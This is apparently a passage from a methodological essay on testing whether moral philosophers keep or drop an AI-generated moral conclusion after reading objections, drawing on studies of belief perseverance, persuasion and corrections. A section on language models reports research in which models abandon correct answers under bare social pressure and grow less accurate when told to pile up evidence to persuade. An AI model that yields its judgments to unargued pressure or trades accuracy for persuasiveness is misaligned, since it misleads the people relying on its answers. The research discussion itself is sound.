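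The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, can show whether giving a first answer affects people's final answers. It randomly divides people into four groups. Two groups give a first answer and two don't, and one group in each pair gets the objections. All four answer at the end. Because the organisers can't know who endorses (3) without asking, they have to use the whole panel and compare the percentages who accept (3) at the end.

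| | Read objections | Read no objections |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a first answer | 34% accept (3) | 40% accept (3) |
| Gave no first answer | 22% accept (3) | 40% accept (3) |

The objections lowered acceptance by 18 points among experts who gave no first answer, but by only 6 among those who did. The 12-point difference would be the effect of having answered before. In this example, the right-hand column is the same in both rows, so answering first affected acceptance only when experts also faced objections. If the figures there had been 30% and 40%, recording an answer would itself have lowered acceptance (3), perhaps because some experts noticed, while writing down their reasons, that these were weak.

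The design needs many people. With 50 experts in each group, the margin of error on those 12 points is about 26 points either way. With 200 in each group, or 800 altogether, it is still about 13. No panel of moral philosophers will be that large. But the question is about the procedure rather than (3), so the organisers could use philosophy students, who are easier to find, and treat the result as a rough guide to how recording affects experts.

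### How far arguments move moral judgments

Experiments suggest that most endorsers will keep their answer. Stanley and colleagues had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other one, or both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the differences were consistently small. People usually kept their decision whatever reasons they read, and their first decision predicted their final one much better than the reasons did.

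Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) seemed to have found a way to make people respond to the strength of a moral argument. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues describe the experiment in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. The participants, 142 people from a Harvard volunteer pool, read about consensual incest between an adult brother and sister, then read either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some rated the behaviour straight away, and others had to wait two minutes first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who waited. The effect was small (partial η² = 0.04), explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain.

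The 2012 result hasn't held up. Herec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 347 students in Brno, who rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7. Without a wait, the averages were 2.52 after the strong argument and 2.37 after the weak one. With a wait, they were 2.37 and 2.23. The strong argument raised the average by about 0.15 points either way, too little to distinguish from chance. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which reports this study and a second one with 717 students, found a very small effect of argument strength in the larger sample and again no effect of the wait. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a replication database, lists two more failed replications of the 2012 paper, though at least one concerned a different experiment, on whether people judge dilemmas differently after solving reasoning puzzles.

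Incest may be an unusually hard case. Most of the Czech and Slovak students found it clearly unacceptable, and Herec and colleagues suggest that they were less liberal than the Harvard sample. An endorser who has believed (3) for three weeks has much less to overcome. But the replications suggest that making people wait won't be enough to make them respond to an objection's quality. Writing a reply requires more of them than waiting does.

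A counterexample may change people's minds more than a general reason does. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) reports two experiments with people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever has the best results overall. Participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged it wrong to do that. Afterwards they believed the principle less, and the change lasted for as long as the researchers tested it. The participants had to notice the conflict between the case and the principle themselves. The drunk driver challenges (3), also a general principle, in the same way. If philosophers react as the participants did, the rebutting objections will cause more reversals than the undercutting ones, even when the undercutting ones are better. The organisers should therefore report which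 objections each endorser who reversed had failed to answer.

Longer exposure to arguments also changes minds, though not by much. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and compared them with 62 students who didn't take it. At the beginning and end of the semester, both groups rated their views on a 7-point scale for controversies such as eating meat and reparations for slavery. Across the twelve issues the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points further than the others'. The philosophy students had chosen to take the course, although the two groups began with similar views.

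The students whose views changed most were those who came to rely less on intuition. Students who said they had come to rely more on deliberation grew more confident but were no more likely to have changed their views. Similarly, an endorser in the session who writes four replies and goes from 80% to 90% confident in (3) may be more confident only because of an hour's hard work. The organisers should look at the judges' marks before concluding anything more from the increase.

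### How many endorsers the comparison needs

Suppose the organisers have 50 endorsers in the strong-objection group and 50 in the group without objections. Fifteen of the first group reverse (30%) and six of the second (12%), a difference of 18 points. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50) = 0.18 ± 0.16,

or from about 2 to 34 points. The objections probably did something, since the interval excludes zero. But the result fits objections that changed one mind in fifty, and it also fits objections that changed one in three. An organiser who wanted to know whether (3) had faced a serious challenge would still not know.

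Even this result would require a large panel. If 40% of experts endorse (3), finding 100 endorsers takes a panel of 250, and a panel of 53 leaves only ten in each group. If three reversed in one group and one in the other, the interval would run from about −14 to 54 points, and the formula is unreliable with so few people. Adding a weak-objection group would leave seven in each.

Ratings make better use of a small panel than yes-or-no answers. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 12%, the organisers need nearly 80 endorsers per group. If they compare average ratings instead, and ratings follow a bell curve, about 40 per group would be enough, because the average reflects changes, such as a fall from 7 to 5, that may not change a yes-or-no answer.

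They could also ask each expert about several conclusions. Fifty-three experts who each endorse two out of five new conclusions provide 106 endorsements, roughly as many as in the example. These provide less evidence than endorsements from 106 different people, since a stubborn expert will resist objections to every conclusion. The result would also apply to the model's conclusions in general and reveal little about (3) in particular. A study with a small panel should keep only the strong-objection and no-objection groups and publish the endorsers' replies in full. Ten philosophers' written answers to the point about apology could be more informative than the number who changed their minds, particularly if nobody found a good answer.

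### Pilots with language models

Language models are convenient endorsers because they can go through the whole procedure in an afternoon. One informal pilot put ten dilemmas, mostly from classic texts, to three models, three times each, then presented a counterargument and asked again. Eleven of the 90 answers changed. Mistral Large never changed its answer, while Qwen 2.5 72B changed six of its 30. When asked whether a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian deserves harsher judgment than an equally reckless one who doesn't, Qwen switched from yes to no all three times, which would affect any test of (3) that used it as an endorser. The pilot included no bad counterarguments, so its results don't show whether the models were responding to good reasons or tend to agree with whoever spoke last.

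Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to separate these by pushing models in both directions. They put 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, to nine models and collected 972,000 responses under pressure. The pressure was a claim, without argument, that experts or most people favoured one answer. For the moral questions, they used the labels of the existing ETHICS benchmark as the "right" answers, without claiming that these were objectively true.

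On factual questions, strong pressure towards the right answer corrected 40.2% of wrong answers, and strong pressure towards the wrong one made the models abandon 31.8% of right answers. On moral questions the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, so the models gave way about equally often in both directions. Asking them to reason briefly first raised both figures to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently of what others thought lowered both to about 17%.

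The equal figures may be weaker evidence about moral judgment than they seem. Before any pressure, the models got 50.3% of the moral questions right on average, when guessing would get half. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, it can't tell a push towards the label from a push away from it, so the two should have about the same effect. It is harder to explain in this way how often the models gave way. In the seven models where Kim and Flanigan could measure it, misleading pressure changed 41.2% of the moral answers and 19.3% of the factual answers that the models had given with more than 90% probability. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

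Models would still make poor substitutes for experts. If a bare claim about what most people think can change a third of a model's moral answers, then a model changing its answer after hearing the point about apology doesn't show that the point is good. The organisers could make the model less likely to change its answers by telling it to judge independently, but then they would be choosing the survival rate themselves. Running one model a thousand times doesn't produce a thousand judges, because every copy has the same blind spots. The first round tests whether people who understand ethics accept the conclusion, and a model's acceptance wouldn't show that they do.

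Models are more useful for rehearsals. The organisers could give several of them the apology objection, the surgeon objection, and a bare claim that most ethicists reject (3), all at the same length, and check the replies for misunderstandings. If model after model takes the apology objection to mean that the rifleman owes the walkers nothing, the wording probably needs work, and it is better to find this out before fifty philosophers read it.

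## Why endorsers may hold on to an unsound conclusion

An endorser may read the point about apology, admit they have no reply, and still say that the rifleman owes the walkers money. This could be reasonable, since some endorsers have grounds for (3) that the model never mentioned. It could also be belief perseverance, which psychologists study by giving people false evidence, telling them it was false, and measuring how much of the belief remains.

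### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then revealed that these results had been assigned at random before the test. According to Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, the participants understood and accepted this. Even so, the false results still influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the test and overheard the correction also kept their first impressions.

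Anderson and colleagues tested whether people would cling in the same way to a theory they had no personal stake in. They had Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest.

In the first experiment, all the students who read these cases wrote a page explaining the pattern. The researchers then told two-thirds of them that the information was fictitious and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship. Next, the students answered five new questions by estimating how much more often a superior firefighter would choose the risky option than an inferior one. Students who had read no cases guessed 19 percentage points more often. After the correction, those who had read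 about a successful risk-taker guessed 32 points more often, and those who had read about a successful cautious man guessed 6 points less often.

The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. These are the average estimates, with ten students behind each one.

| What students did after reading the cases | Risk-taker had succeeded | Cautious man had succeeded | Gap |
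|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no correction | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the cases were invented | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned the cases were invented, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

After the correction, the two halves of the class no longer had different evidence, so the gap should have been close to zero. About 45% of it remained among students who had written nothing, and 84% among those who had written an explanation. These percentages are rough because there were so few students. The effect of explaining was statistically significant when the researchers combined their three measures of belief, but one of the three, taken alone, showed no significant effect.

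The explanations suggest why. Some students described a brave firefighter running into a burning building while his timid colleague stood by. Others described a careful man who weighed the risks while a reckless one plunged into danger. Both stories are believable, and neither depends on the two firefighters being real, so learning that the cases were invented didn't weaken them. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker worried that, in the other half of the experiment, "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

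The endorser who wrote "He gambled with the walkers' lives for fun. He shouldn't get that for free" may be in a similar position. The point about apology doesn't weaken that reason, even if the endorser thought of it only because the model had just persuaded them.

### Whether to ask for reasons

In the first round, the organisers ask endorsers "Why do you accept it?" Giving such reasons seems to have made the students' theories harder to dislodge. In research on correcting false news, *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern across 52 samples with 6,878 participants in total. False beliefs persisted more strongly, and corrections worked less well, when people had come up with reasons to support the false information. However, the samples came from only 20 experiments, on subjects such as a warehouse fire, a robbery and a political candidate's donors, according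 to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct 'Fake News'*. The comparison was also between studies that differed in other ways.

Moral reasons differ somewhat from stories about firefighters. The story of the brave rescuer is a guess that only facts about real firefighters could confirm. But if it really is unfair for the rifleman to have his fun for free, that supports (3) no matter when the endorser thought of it. So an endorser who keeps (3) for a reason they wrote down in the first round isn't necessarily making the students' mistake. The organisers need to find out how often endorsers would have found that reason convincing if the model's arguments hadn't first persuaded them of the conclusion.

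With a large panel, the organisers could ask a random half of the experts to write down their reasons in the first round and the other half to give only ratings, then compare the percentage of each half that accepts (3) at the end. If 35% of those who wrote reasons accept it and only 25% of the others do, writing has probably entrenched some people. A small panel has too few experts for this comparison, so the organisers should ask all of them for reasons. Otherwise they couldn't tell which endorsers rely on the model's argument. To reduce perseverance, they could also ask for the best explanation of the opposite view, as Anderson and colleagues suggest.

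Asking endorsers to restate the argument at the start of the second round is probably less risky. In Anderson and colleagues' first experiment, some students misunderstood the task and repeated the details of the two cases without offering a general principle. After the correction, their beliefs persisted less than those of students who had offered one. The difference was in the same direction in the second experiment but wasn't significant.

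Explaining perseverance to people may also help. Ross and his colleagues found that discussing it openly with participants was generally enough to remove their false impressions of themselves. But an endorser who hears the explanation just before the last question may take it as a hint to drop (3). The organisers should therefore explain perseverance only after recording the main result, and then ask the question again.

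### How much belief should remain

In the firefighter experiments, the researchers knew how much belief should remain after the correction, because they had invented all the evidence. Anderson and colleagues note that in everyday disputes people usually can't say how much a challenge ought to change someone's mind. The organisers face this difficulty with (3). The point about apology may be right, but nobody can confirm it the way the researchers could confirm that the firefighters were fictional.

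The organisers could estimate perseverance better with the seeded argument, whose flaw they planted. After revealing the flaw, they could ask whether the endorsers still accept that the rifleman owes each walker what he would have owed had he shot them. A separate group of experts would rate that claim without seeing an argument for it. If 5% of these experts and 25% of the former endorsers accept the claim, perseverance probably explains most of the difference, and the rest comes from the few endorsers who have found a good reason of their own.

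The organisers could also write two flawed arguments for opposite conclusions and give each to a random half of a new group. One half would read that the rifleman owes full compensation for a shooting, and the other that he owes the walkers nothing, not even an apology. If the two halves still disagreed after learning about both flaws, at least one half would be holding on to a mistake. No one has tried this with philosophers, and it would show whether they are better than Stanford undergraduates at giving up an argument they have learned is flawed.

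A comparison group also matters because people may say a correction worked if it lowered endorsers' confidence, or only if it undid the argument's effect. Suppose experts who see only the bare statement of (3) give it 20% on average, endorsers give it 80% after reading the model's argument, and the same endorsers give it 50% after the point about apology. The objection lowered their confidence by 30 points, but they are still 30 points more confident than the experts who never read the argument.

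In 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether to combine the fall after a correction with what remains. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science gave each remaining effect a minus sign and combined it with the effects of correction, so the example above would come out as zero. The average was 0.11 standard deviations, which isn't significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that readers were taking this to mean that corrections do almost nothing. In *Reply to Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended combining the two but reported the effect of correction alone as 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. That is much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 in the 2017 analysis. The organisers should report the fall and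 what remains separately.

Chan and Albarracin also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Researchers who study correction may leave out experiments in which the correction failed, and those who study perseverance may leave out experiments in which little belief persevered. The classic experiments may therefore make people look more stubborn than they are.

Some researchers have found very little perseverance. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants believed in an event that the researchers had falsely suggested to them. After the researchers explained what they had done, 6.8% still believed in it, and three days later 8% did. These participants learned that the event hadn't happened, whereas the firefighter students learned only that two cases weren't evidence. An endorser who accepts the point about apology is more like the firefighter students, because (3) might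 still be true.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews evidence that explaining why a claim is wrong, and what to believe instead, works better than merely withdrawing it. If a critic writes only that "repair" is ambiguous, the endorser still has no account of what the rifleman should do. The critic can offer a replacement for (3) by adding that the rifleman owes the walkers an apology and a serious effort never to do it again. Chan, Jones and colleagues also found that more detailed corrections worked better, although, to their surprise, more detail was also associated with greater persistence of the misinformation.

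### Why confidence may rise after an attack

Endorsers who keep (3) may also leave the session more confident in it. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) describes 2002 experiments in which the psychologists Tormala and Petty had people argue against a message they disagreed with. Some believed that the message contained compelling reasons, and others that its reasons were weak. Both groups kept about the same opinion afterwards, but those who thought they had resisted compelling reasons were more certain of it. In later experiments, certainty rose when the message came from an expert source but not from an inexpert one, and mainly among people who thought hard about the message.

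The second round meets all of these conditions. Endorsers know they are reading the best objections the organisers could find, some of the objections come from specialists, and endorsers spend an hour writing replies. Some increase in confidence would be fair, because a belief has passed a real test if a good reply answers a good objection to it. But confidence can also rise when an objection only sounds strong.

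Researchers at Iowa State University demonstrated this in the 2023 paper. They showed the same three arguments against drug testing for welfare recipients to 241 students who favoured it. Half the students read beforehand that these were the strongest arguments available, and half that they were the weakest. The students then wrote down their thoughts, and a computer gave everyone 9 out of 10 after a sham analysis. It told some students that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had strongly supported their own opinion.

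Students who believed they had refuted the message averaged 7.0 for certainty on a 9-point scale if they thought the arguments strong, and 6.1 if they thought them weak. Students who believed they had supported their own opinion averaged about 6.5 and 6.7, so the perceived strength of the arguments made no real difference. A second experiment, in which 287 students read a proposal that students should work for their university, had a similar result, with averages after refutation of 6.9 and 6.4. The paper gives this difference as 0.53 standard deviations, the same as in the first experiment, but the averages and spreads it reports imply about 0.34.

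The students gave no certainty rating before the attack, so the experiments can't show whether the "strong" label raised certainty or the "weak" label lowered it. The researchers also admit they don't know whether students fully believed the computer. Still, a label and a fake score changed how sure students were, even though the arguments stayed the same.

The organisers can avoid some of this by calling the texts "objections to the argument", without the word "strongest". They should also have endorsers mark their own replies out of 10 after they answer the first-round questions again. In the plan so far, they do the marking just before, and an endorser who has just given themselves a 9 may feel surer of (3) as a result.

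A reply can support a conclusion without refuting the objection to it. "He gambled with their lives" supports (3) but doesn't mention the objection, and the endorser could have written it without reading the point about apology. If an endorser's confidence rests on such replies, the quality of the objection has had little chance to affect that confidence.

### Whether objections can backfire

If confidence can rise after an attack, objections might make some endorsers believe (3) more than before. Psychologists call this a backfire effect, and it seems to be rare. *Processing political misinformation* recounts the best-known example, in which Nyhan and Reifler found in 2005 that a correction strengthened conservatives' belief that investigators had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In 2006, however, the correction led conservatives to update their belief appropriately. The paper's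 own two experiments found no backfire, since belief in the false claims stayed lower after an explanation than before it.

*Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce another such effect, from a 2017 study of vaccine myths. The researchers replaced single questions with sets of questions, because single questions are often unreliable and can make a correction seem to have backfired. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports that Swire-Thompson and colleagues had the same worry and also suspected that some participants guess the aim of an experiment and answer accordingly.

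If four endorsers go from 6 to 7 after reading the objections, the organisers shouldn't conclude that the objections backfired until they have checked how many endorsers in the group without objections did the same. They could also replace the single rating of (3) with three or four questions, such as whether a court should make the rifleman pay and whether he would wrong the walkers by refusing. On the usual evidence, a good objection will lower most people's confidence somewhat but seldom remove the belief. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, sums up the research on corrections the same way.

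### When holding on is reasonable

Anderson and colleagues didn't think perseverance is always a mistake. When a theory already has good support from several sources, they argued, it may be more irrational to accept a challenge to it without suspicion than to be suspicious. They also pointed out that discredited evidence can remind people of good evidence they had neglected, or show them a mechanism they hadn't thought of. But they were struck by how thin their own students' original evidence had been.

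Even reasonable suspicion of an objection can mislead an endorser, because it leads them to check the objection more carefully than the model's argument. Suppose an endorser reads the argument quickly and has a 20% chance of spotting any given flaw, but studies the objection closely and has a 60% chance. If each contains one equally serious flaw, the endorser will find only the objection's flaw 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and only the argument's flaw 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). They are therefore six times as likely to conclude that only the objection is flawed as to conclude that only the argument is. The flaw they found is real, so they are right to give the objection less weight, but they should also remember how little time they spent looking for flaws in the argument.

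Most endorsers of (3) lack a long record of support for it. They first read it three weeks ago, in a single text that a model wrote to convince them. They may have believed premise 1 for years, and can reasonably be suspicious of objections to it, but they have no such history with the step from repair to money.

A bolder defence starts from knowledge. Philosophers call it the dogmatism paradox, because each step looks harmless and the result is absurd.

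1. I know that (3) is true.
2. If (3) is true, any evidence against it is misleading.
3. I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
4. So I should ignore all evidence against (3), including evidence I haven't seen yet.

A common reply is that people can lose knowledge. An endorser might know (3) on Monday and, after reading about the drunk driver on Tuesday, no longer be justified in believing it. Step 1 is then false, so they can't use it to dismiss the drunk driver case. But an endorser probably doesn't know (3) even on Monday, since they are 90% confident in a new conclusion on the strength of one argument. The paradox also doesn't justify dismissing undercutting objections. The model's argument for (3) may be bad even if (3) is true, so the point about apology needn't be misleading.

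A more plausible defence is that people can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding its flaw. To cross a room, you must first get halfway, then cover half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems that nobody can cross a room. Many people couldn't say what is wrong with this reasoning, but they would be foolish to doubt that they can cross a room, because they are far surer of that than of any step in the argument.

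An endorser can use the same defence for the belief that the rifleman did something wrong. If a clever critic argued that nobody can wrong people without affecting them, the endorser could reject the argument and leave others to find the false premise. The defence is much harder to use for the belief that the rifleman owes each walker money, because hardly anyone would have found that obvious before reading the model's text. It is more useful to the experts who rejected (3). Someone who finds it absurd that a drunk driver must track down and pay everyone he swerved past can dismiss the model's argument without knowing which step fails, and may well be right.

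An endorser without a reply could also reasonably wait if they suspect that a model-written objection contains a hidden mistake. An experienced philosopher has some evidence for this suspicion, since human raters in Drucker and Mahowald's study accepted only 32% of a model's counterexamples. This excuse gets weaker once the organisers have screened the objections, and weaker still if the endorser still can't find the mistake four weeks later.

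### Telling a reasoned survival from a stubborn one

The endorsers' written replies are the best evidence of why they kept (3). These are four invented replies to the point about apology.

| Reply | What the endorser has done |
|---|---|
| "I still think he should pay." | Repeated the conclusion |
| "He gambled with their lives for fun." | Supported the conclusion without meeting the objection |
| "Repair has to cost the wrongdoer something, and an apology is free." | Met the objection |
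| "He owes them money only if they find out and are frightened." | Narrowed the conclusion |

The third reply gives a reason why "repair" should mean payment. It may not be good enough, since the rifleman could bear a cost by giving money to a hospital, and the walkers would get nothing. But the endorser has understood the critic's claim and answered it. The second reply would be just as true if the rifleman owed only an apology. The organisers could ask their judges to check whether a reply would still be true if the objection were right. If so, it doesn't answer the objection, although it may be an independent reason for (3).

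Careful philosophers often respond to a good objection by narrowing their conclusion, but narrowing can also hide a reversal. The fourth reply implies that the rifleman in the original story owes nothing, because the walkers went home without knowing. An endorser who gives this reply has given up (3) and may not have noticed. The organisers should therefore ask about (3) in its original words, then ask each endorser to write the version they now accept. They should count the first answer as the result and publish the rewritten versions alongside it.

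Some narrowed versions only avoid the critic's example. "Whoever imposes a serious risk owes compensation, unless they were driving" does this without giving a reason why driving should be special. "Whoever imposes a serious risk for no good purpose owes compensation" is better, because purpose plausibly matters and the principle covers cases that nobody has mentioned. The organisers can test it with a new case, such as a man who sets off illegal fireworks over sleeping campers. An endorser who applies the new principle and accepts the result has probably thought it through. But the drunk driver had no good purpose either, so the endorser still needs to answer that case.

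An endorser's ratings for the premises can reveal perseverance that the replies don't. Suppose the two endorsers from the first round, who both gave the step to (3) a 95% chance of being right, now give it 30% because of the point about apology. The chance that the model's whole argument works has fallen from about 68% to 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30, or about 22%. By their original figures, confidence in (3) should fall from 90% to about 75% for the first endorser, who had other reasons, and from 70% to about 26% for the second, who relied on the model's argument. If the second endorser admits that the step is probably wrong and still reports 70%, something other than the argument is sustaining the belief. It may be a reason they found since the first round, in which case they should be able to write it down.

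The organisers can also check whether such reasons are as convincing as the endorsers think. They could show (3) and the sentence "He gambled with the walkers' lives for fun, and he shouldn't get that for free" to experts who have never seen the model's argument. If many of them accept (3) on that basis, the first endorser's 75% looks reasonable. If almost none do, the reason probably seems strong to the endorser only because the model had already persuaded them that the rifleman should pay.

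## Why endorsers may give up a sound conclusion

Even if (3) is true and the rifleman does owe the walkers money, some endorsers may drop that conclusion in the second round. One well-written text persuaded them to accept a moral conclusion that was new to them, so another could persuade them to give it up, whether or not the second text is right. Other reversals may have little to do with the content of the objections. Endorsers can give up a sound conclusion in at least six ways without meeting a good objection.

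| Why the endorser reverses | What the organisers would see |
|---|---|
| The objection is persuasive but faulty | Many endorsers reverse because of the same objection, and outside readers find a mistake in it |
| The critic had the last word | Endorsers who read the critic last reverse more often than those who read the model last |
| The objection is too long or intricate to check | The endorser can't restate it and writes only that it "seems right" |
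| Fatigue | Replies get shorter during the session, and whichever objection comes last does the most damage |
| Pressure from the ordinary view | The endorser writes that nobody else believes (3), and often returns to it within days |
| Wishing to seem open-minded | Ratings fall as much after a weak objection as after a strong one, while the written replies still defend (3) |

Some of these reasons are hard to tell apart. If the last objection does the most damage, the endorser may be tired, or may give too much weight to whatever they read most recently. To find out which, the organisers could split the session over two days for half the endorsers. A night's rest should cure the tiredness, but the critic would still have spoken last. The closest evidence about philosophers comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work on how the order of cases affects judgment, but they didn't test the effect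 of who speaks last in an argument.

Giving in to the ordinary view is sometimes reasonable. If twenty experts read the model's argument and reject (3), an endorser has reason to wonder what they noticed. Nobody believed (3) before the model proposed it, but that is much weaker evidence against (3), because nobody had considered it.

### How far AI arguments move people

The organisers should worry about persuasive but faulty objections because a model will write some of them, and models are now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether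 the persuader was a person or an AI. These are the average shifts in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
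| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though they had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost again after coaching, in which they studied the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

An endorser of (3) who faces an objection is most like the people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking to the AI, 48% of these opponents supported it, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. Some of them might have switched without hearing any argument.

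In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. The AI therefore affected what people did with their money as well as where they set a slider, though they had only £1 to give.

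The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their views. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may also have given people less chance to think of counterarguments.

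In the moral test, endorsers read a few objections of similar length at their own pace, so a model would lose much of this advantage, as well as the advantage of conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and that talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Written objections should therefore cause fewer reversals, both good and bad, than a conversation would.

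### Persuasion and accuracy

The 2025 experiments also tested whether more persuasive messages are less accurate. Nearly 77,000 people talked to one of 19 models about political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, of which 81% were accurate. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it made the model less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

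False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and one training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. More likely, a model told to pile up facts starts to run out of true ones. The models in that study are now old, but in the 2026 experiments the number of claims still predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

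Moral objections contain fewer factual claims than arguments about immigration or tax, and the point about apology contains none. But a critic might add that no court has ever awarded damages for a danger that hurt nobody, and few endorsers would look that up during the session. The organisers should check such claims beforehand and cut any they can't confirm.

### Moral judgments and how long they stay changed

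Models can shift moral attitudes as well as political ones, though political attitudes may be easier to shift. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, and another to argue from the best overall consequences. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the models a week later, and judged them alone again after another two weeks. Each model strengthened the kind of moral thinking it argued from and left the other kind roughly unchanged.

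Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, though the difference in inclination to follow rules had shrunk by about 40%.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that these changes can spread to other issues. People who had discussed the dilemmas with the rule-based model became more inclined to follow rules, and the researchers linked this change to lower support for policies the model had never mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation. Similarly, an objection focused on the cost of tracking down every walker might make an endorser think more about consequences in general. They could then drop (3) without finding anything wrong with premise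 1 or 2.

Moral advice can also persuade people without good reasons. In a preregistered experiment reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 490 people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when someone online offers $300. The participants then asked a chatbot about other problems. It gave some participants useful advice and others absurd advice, in one case recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. When the participants read the chatbot's advice on the original dilemma, their answers changed by 18.5 points out of 100 on average, and the absurd chatbot was as persuasive as the useful one. In another experiment, advice with good reasons moved people no more than advice with none, although obviously bad reasons may have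 made it less persuasive.

An endorser could react to an objection in the same way, dropping (3) because a critic recommends doing so. To find out how common this is, the organisers could show some endorsers only a verdict, such as "Some ethicists who read this argument think the rifleman owes only an apology." If endorsers reverse as often after reading this verdict as after reading the full objection, the reasons in the objection have little effect.

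The organisers should also hide who wrote each objection until everyone has given their final answers. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which participants all read the same message opposing their view, and those who believed an AI had written it were more receptive. Landes and colleagues found no such difference in how far people followed moral advice, but hiding the author does no harm.

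### Whether philosophers are as easy to move

None of these experiments used moral philosophers, who know more about moral arguments than the general public. Knowledge helped a little in the 2026 experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. Philosophers can also check most moral objections by thinking, and endorsers have an hour to write replies, rather than 14 minutes to respond to a chatbot.

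Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of cases swayed philosophers as much as other academics, and Horvath and Wiegmann found only a slight advantage for ethicists. Those experiments tested reactions to how a case is presented, and philosophers may be much better at judging arguments. Nobody seems to have measured how many philosophers would change their minds in response to a persuasive but faulty objection.

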